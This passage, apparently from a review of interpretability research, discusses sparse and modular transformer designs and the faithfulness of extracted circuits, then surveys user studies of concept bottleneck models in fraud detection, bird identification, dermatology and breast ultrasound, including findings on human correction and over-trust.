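How much smaller a sparse model's circuits look also depends on whether researchers count connections or nodes. OpenAI's researchers counted connections, and a sparse network has fewer of them. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers and compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, respectively. But they had slightly more nodes. The dense circuits used 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the circuits of the four main pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Zhang also limited how far normalisation could amplify the remaining activations, and found that without this limit the pruned circuits would have looked smaller.

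Zhang's models were made sparse only after training, so Zhang's result doesn't refute the finding about models trained to be sparse. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two tasks.

A readable circuit that gives the right answers can still misdescribe the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a method that explains a trained model by learning a simpler replacement for some of its layers. In a toy model whose logic the researchers knew, the method could describe a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that produced the same output.

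A small circuit is therefore easier to read, but its size doesn't make it more likely to be faithful. If researchers search for the smallest circuit that does a task, they may well select one that passes the search's test without being faithful. Testing the circuit on inputs that the search never used, such as the very long lists, gives better evidence of faithfulness.

### Describing one weight at a time

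Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

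About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably on ten new samples of text. Drori's sparse and dense models allow the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. In the sparse model, 9.6% of weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. In one neuron that responded to numbers, different incoming weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

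This is good evidence that sparse training makes the parts of a model easier to describe, and it does not depend on the disputed search. But most of the nonzero weights still failed, and the share that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models under study stayed the same. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

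### Making an existing model sparse

Developers may not need to train a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix *W* of a trained model by a product of two sparse matrices, *W* ≈ *AB*. This adds a set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs.

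They did this to all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of the small language model GPT-2, then adjusted the remaining values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. The process used 21 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion, not counting GPT-2's original training text.

On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse did almost no harm, or even helped. Those circuits could do the task, but the model did not need them. This conflicts with OpenAI's ablation results. One possible reason is that the two groups chose circuits differently. Yan and colleagues ranked nodes by estimated importance, whereas OpenAI's researchers trained switches to select them, having found that this gives much smaller circuits than ranking.

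Dense models may also be easier to interpret than people assumed. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as a few active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in an ordinary model can be described with about as few feed-forward neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If so, part of the advantage of imposed sparsity could come from comparing it with poor methods for interpreting dense models.

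### Separate streams and nearby neurons

Designers can also restrict where each part of a network writes its output. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits this stream in two. Attention layers write only to a "token stream", which starts with the representations of the input words, and feed-forward layers write only to a "context stream", which starts at zero.

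The design also limits mixing between attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. With independent mixing, each head has its own slice of the stream and cannot pass content to the others. With Kronecker mixing, one head can pass its content to another only after multiplying all of it by a single number. Six heads therefore need just 36 numbers, which people can read as a table of who sends what to whom. Dense mixing has no such limit. Kerce and Fox compared these levels in models of about 29 million parameters that they trained on school materials:

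| Mixing in attention layers | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These figures don't include the increase in loss from splitting the model into two streams, because all four models have two streams. In a separate test with Kronecker mixing, one stream gave a loss of 2.58 and two gave 2.67, about 3.5% more. If the increases compound, the Kronecker design's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the fully independent design's is about 12% higher.

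Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this to confirm that the two streams have separate functions. The result shows that the model depends more on the token stream, but it doesn't show that the streams' names describe what they carry. Attention is the only operation that brings in information from other words, and it writes to the token stream, so much of what people would call context arrives there. The separation is also partial, because both kinds of layer read the sum of the two streams, and each attention head uses all of that sum to compute its attention weights.

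The limits on mixing seemed to encourage specialisation. In the model with independent attention, one head picked out a pronoun's referent 48% of the time, compared with 25–30% for heads in the dense model. Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention after training so that each head attended almost entirely to a single word, and the models kept working. They suggest that the architectures learn step-by-step algorithms, but the dense model held up about as well as the others, so this test provides little evidence about the constraint's effect.

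Brain-inspired modular training uses distance instead of separate streams. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalises longer and stronger connections more, so neurons that work together tend to end up close to one another. The resulting clusters are easy to see, but they need not have different functions. Zhang cites earlier work on image networks trained to form clusters. Those networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular classes of image.

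### When a task needs many connections

Suppose the right answer is the sum of 100 independent inputs that vary equally. A neuron with ten connections can account for only a tenth of the variation in that sum. The network could use ten such neurons and an eleventh to add up their outputs, but that takes an extra layer and 110 connections instead of 100. If the network doesn't have room for the extra layer or connections, its answers will be less accurate however much data it is trained on.

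In OpenAI's models, setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models did better on both. The designers made one exception to sparsity, a dense table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights didn't have to memorise common pairs. The table improved predictions and is easy to read because each entry concerns only two tokens. On more complex tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues think a small amount of this sharing may be useful to a model, in which case stricter limits would reduce performance.

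Designers can instead let the loss determine how sparse a model becomes. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) added a gate to every attention connection between tokens in two already trained models. Further training closed as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. Whenever the loss rose above the target, the training put less weight on closing gates. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo, with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components than in the original models.

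Most attention connections therefore seem unnecessary for ordinary text, and this method is much less likely than a fixed limit to make a model too sparse to perform well. But the target is an average, so performance on a rare task that needs many connections could get worse with little effect on the loss. The feed-forward layers also stay dense, and each open gate passes a whole list of numbers, so it is easier to see which tokens exchange information than to tell what that information is.

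## Studies of people reading and correcting concept-based models

Designers build concept models so that someone can notice a wrong concept, correct it and get a better answer. Most papers test this with a simulated expert, which enters values stored in the dataset and makes mistakes only if researchers add them. Studies with real people are fewer and mostly recent, and some test only part of what concept models are meant to offer. For example, people rated whether Atlas's concept names made sense, but not whether the names helped anyone use the model.

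### How many concepts people can take in

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten pictures of scenes. Three groups got a list of concepts, ticked the ones they could see, and used the resulting scores to work out which of four scene types a model had chosen. A fourth group got example pictures of each type instead.

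| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

(For the concept lists, the last column uses the scene type that scored highest given the concepts people ticked.)

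With longer lists, people took more time and recognised a smaller share of the concepts present, and their predictions did not improve. The concepts also did little better than the example pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants which explanations they preferred, and 82% chose those with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% chose 64. The usual bird model has 112 concepts and Steerling has 33,732. An interface could show just the most important few, but then the user wouldn't see the rest of what produced the answer.

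### Six concepts and a model that is sometimes wrong

The largest study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), used a short list of six concepts and analysed the answers of 705 people. In one experiment people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Everybody judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Some people had no help. Others saw only the model's answer, saw its answer and the six concepts, or saw both and could click on a concept to switch it and see whether the answer changed.

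| Help | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the two columns before them and the model's error rate of one in five. Rounding could change them by four or five points.

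On sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but people who saw only the answer did not. However, the concepts were not significantly better overall than the answer alone in either experiment.

The last column is one of the few direct measures of over-trust in a concept model. When the model was wrong, unaided people seem to have done best, and seeing the concepts did not clearly protect people from the model's mistakes. None of those differences was statistically significant, so they don't prove that concepts did harm. With emails, concepts seem to have helped. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's verdict, a difference that only just reached significance. Perhaps people can treat a doubtful concept as a warning when they know the subject,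 as most do with emails, but not when they are judging an unfamiliar bird such as Le Conte's sparrow.

People who could edit the concepts switched 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones for sparrows. For emails, where the concepts were more subjective, they switched 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. Their edits were therefore far from random, but most of the errors remained, and just over a third of these people never switched anything. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had edited a concept and 79% when they hadn't. Editing may not have caused this difference, since more attentive people may also edit more. There was no such gap on emails.

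Wrong concepts may also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could see but not edit the concepts seemed less willing to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and the decline among people who could not edit was not significant on its own.

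### Trials with clinicians

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a real concept bottleneck model with doctors. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, which the clinicians could adjust with sliders. It was right about 70% of these photographs, and the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. The clinicians never worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

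The seven clinicians who moved any sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who moved none were right 78.0%. Corrections mostly brought the concepts closer to their labels, but only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses did not generally improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts than the clinicians did. Leaked information in the concept scores could also explain why the corrections had little effect, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

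Furby and colleagues also looked for over-trust. Clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 81.8% of the photographs where they corrected nothing and 65.6% of those where they corrected something. Because the model's accuracy was 70%, Furby and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of over-trust and credited corrections with bringing trust closer to the model's accuracy. I find this unconvincing, because a doctor who already doubts a diagnosis is more likely to make corrections, which would produce the same gap even if correcting the model had no effect on her judgement.

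The pattern reversed when 104 lay people played Blackjack with a model's advice. Players agreed with the model more often in games where they had corrected its concepts. They may have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they wanted. Players played better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the advice, but being able to correct the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

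In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on images together with BI-RADS descriptors, the standard terms for features of a lesion such as its shape and margin. Eight junior and senior radiologists detected a larger share of cancers with its help. But the model also uses the image directly, so it is not a strict bottleneck, and the gain may come from its estimate of cancer risk rather than the descriptors. The BI-RADS risk grade it ranked first matched the reference only 28.5% of the time on average, although most mistakes were between neighbouring grades.

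Studies of other explainable systems suggest why user satisfaction is a poor measure here. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that in 24 of 33 assessments, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. Greater trust helps only when the AI is right, and in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), about half of physicians trusted false diagnoses, whatever kind of explanation came with them.

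### Concepts that are missing, and mistakes that people share

A suspicious sender's address is strong evidence of fraud, but it was not among the six concepts in the email experiment. Bogani and colleagues therefore removed the addresses so that people could not classify the emails without using the model. They also chose sparrow photographs in which every listed concept was visible. These choices make the effect of the concepts easier to measure, but they exclude cases where a careful user could notice that the list lacks something important. None of the studies above tests whether people notice a missing concept.

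People may also fail to notice a wrong concept because they would have made the same mistake. The dermatology model learned from SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with clinical labels. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared its labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. Annotators had marked erythema, or redness, far less often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. For example, if they had marked it on half of the light-skinned patients, that ratio would mean they had marked it on about 15% of the dark-skinned ones. Li and colleagues trained a concept model on these labels, and it repeated the pattern on new images. A doctor who overlooks redness on dark skin may then see it missing from the model's readable list of concepts too, and mistake this for independent confirmation. Li and colleagues did not test this on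 doctors.

### Corrections from people who are unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe birds in photographs using probabilities, such as 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. Each person described two birds in 28 respects, which produced 4,984 answers that the researchers later fed to trained models as corrections. By contrast, a simulated expert enters the right value even for a feature the photograph doesn't show, such as the breast colour of a bird seen from behind.

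Some answers changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others changed it from right to wrong. Many people gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Compared with the typical labels for each species, which are only an approximate standard, people's low probabilities were too low on average and their high ones were too high.

Collins and colleagues also simulated uncertainty by making every concept value equally uncertain. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained on definite labels. Training on uncertain labels helped if they were not too uncertain, but it only partly solved the problem with real people's answers, whose uncertainty varies by person and by concept. The original bird annotators could also mark a label "probably", and the models' accuracy after corrections depended, sometimes heavily, on the probability the researchers assigned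 to that word.

These were real human judgements, but the people never saw a model's prediction or chose which concept to correct. The study therefore measures how models respond to fallible input, but doesn't show how people behave after seeing a model's prediction.

### Learning when to ask

If people are sometimes wrong, a model should ask them only when they are more likely to be right than it is. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets a model leave any concept, or the final answer, to a human. A mistake counts as 1 whoever makes it, and asking adds a penalty. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a wing colour and the expert has a 10% chance, asking is worthwhile when the penalty is below 0.2. The model learns these chances from the expert's past answers, so in principle it could learn that an expert is good on average but useless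 on one concept, as the language model was with the robots' knees.

They tested it on small photographs whose listed concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat. The expert's classifications came from people's stored answers, while its concept values were always correct. With no fee, the system was right 98.4% of the time, and the model gave about 82% of the final answers itself. Versions that could hand the expert only the final answer or only the concepts reached 91.9% and 90.7%. At a fee of 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

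On the bird data, the simulated expert always knew the species but made mistakes about concepts, with errors drawn from the annotators' stated uncertainty. Passing both concepts and species to the expert worked no better than passing on the species alone. This suggests that fallible corrections may not help, but the test was somewhat unfair, since there is little reason to ask about a bird's wings when the same person can name the species. Pugnana and colleagues set the same penalty for asking either question, and accept that this is unrealistic because judging a concept should be easier. Nobody in these experiments answered a live request from the model, and a radiologist might answer differently if she knew that the model's confidence was low.

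### Why less harm can mean less help

Verghese and colleagues had shown that a correct value can make an answer worse, and had trained models to avoid this. In November 2026, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined what such training does to corrections that help. They measured harm as the average increase in the task loss, counting only corrections that raise it, and useful gain as the average decrease, counting only those that lower it. Then

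loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 1.00. One has a harm of 0.10 and a gain of 0.30, so it ends at 0.80. The other has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15, so it ends at 0.90. The second model does half the harm but gives worse answers, because it responds half as much to corrections. A model that ignored every correction would do no harm. Harm can also fall because a model starts out worse, so that a bad correction can do less damage.

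Lai and colleagues found the weaker response in models that diagnose breast ultrasound images through six descriptors. They compared training that minimises the average loss over possible corrections with training that minimises the worst loss, and started both kinds of model from the same uncorrected prediction. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 combinations of training and test data, but it reduced useful gain by more every time. When models were trained and tested on the same single collection, the lost gain was about twice the avoided harm. The 21 results share models and images, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies.

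On birds, they repeated Verghese and colleagues' experiment with 80 concept lists. The monotonic loss again made harmful orders of correction much rarer, but it also raised the task loss before, during and after correction for all 80 lists. The largest average harm fell by about 0.004 nats, while the loss before any correction rose by about 0.005, so the higher starting loss could account for the whole improvement. Shrinking the response of a model trained without the monotonic loss, typically to about 13% of its normal size, reduced harm by the same amount and gave a lower loss.

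The damage on birds was slight, and accuracy hardly changed. The ultrasound losses were larger, but those models were poor at recognising descriptors. On one of the three collections, they did worse on every descriptor than a model that always guessed the most common value. A separate test on 146 cases found an effect in the same direction but was inconclusive. Because the models shared a starting point, the comparison also covers only their responses to corrections, not complete models that a hospital might choose between.

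The "corrections" in the audit were again stored labels. Experienced readers had made them, but no radiologist decided what to correct while looking at the model's answer.

### Use in practice

There is no documented case of a hospital, company or public body relying on a concept bottleneck model in routine work and reporting the results. Zhong and colleagues intend their system as a second opinion for difficult cases. They have published a demonstration and tested the system in a reader study with eight radiologists, but they have not reported routine use.

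We therefore don't know how often a busy clinician would correct a concept. Five of the twelve dermatology clinicians never corrected one, even though the study was about corrections. About a third of Bogani and colleagues' volunteers who had the option never corrected one either, although the most accurate people in each group could win a bonus.
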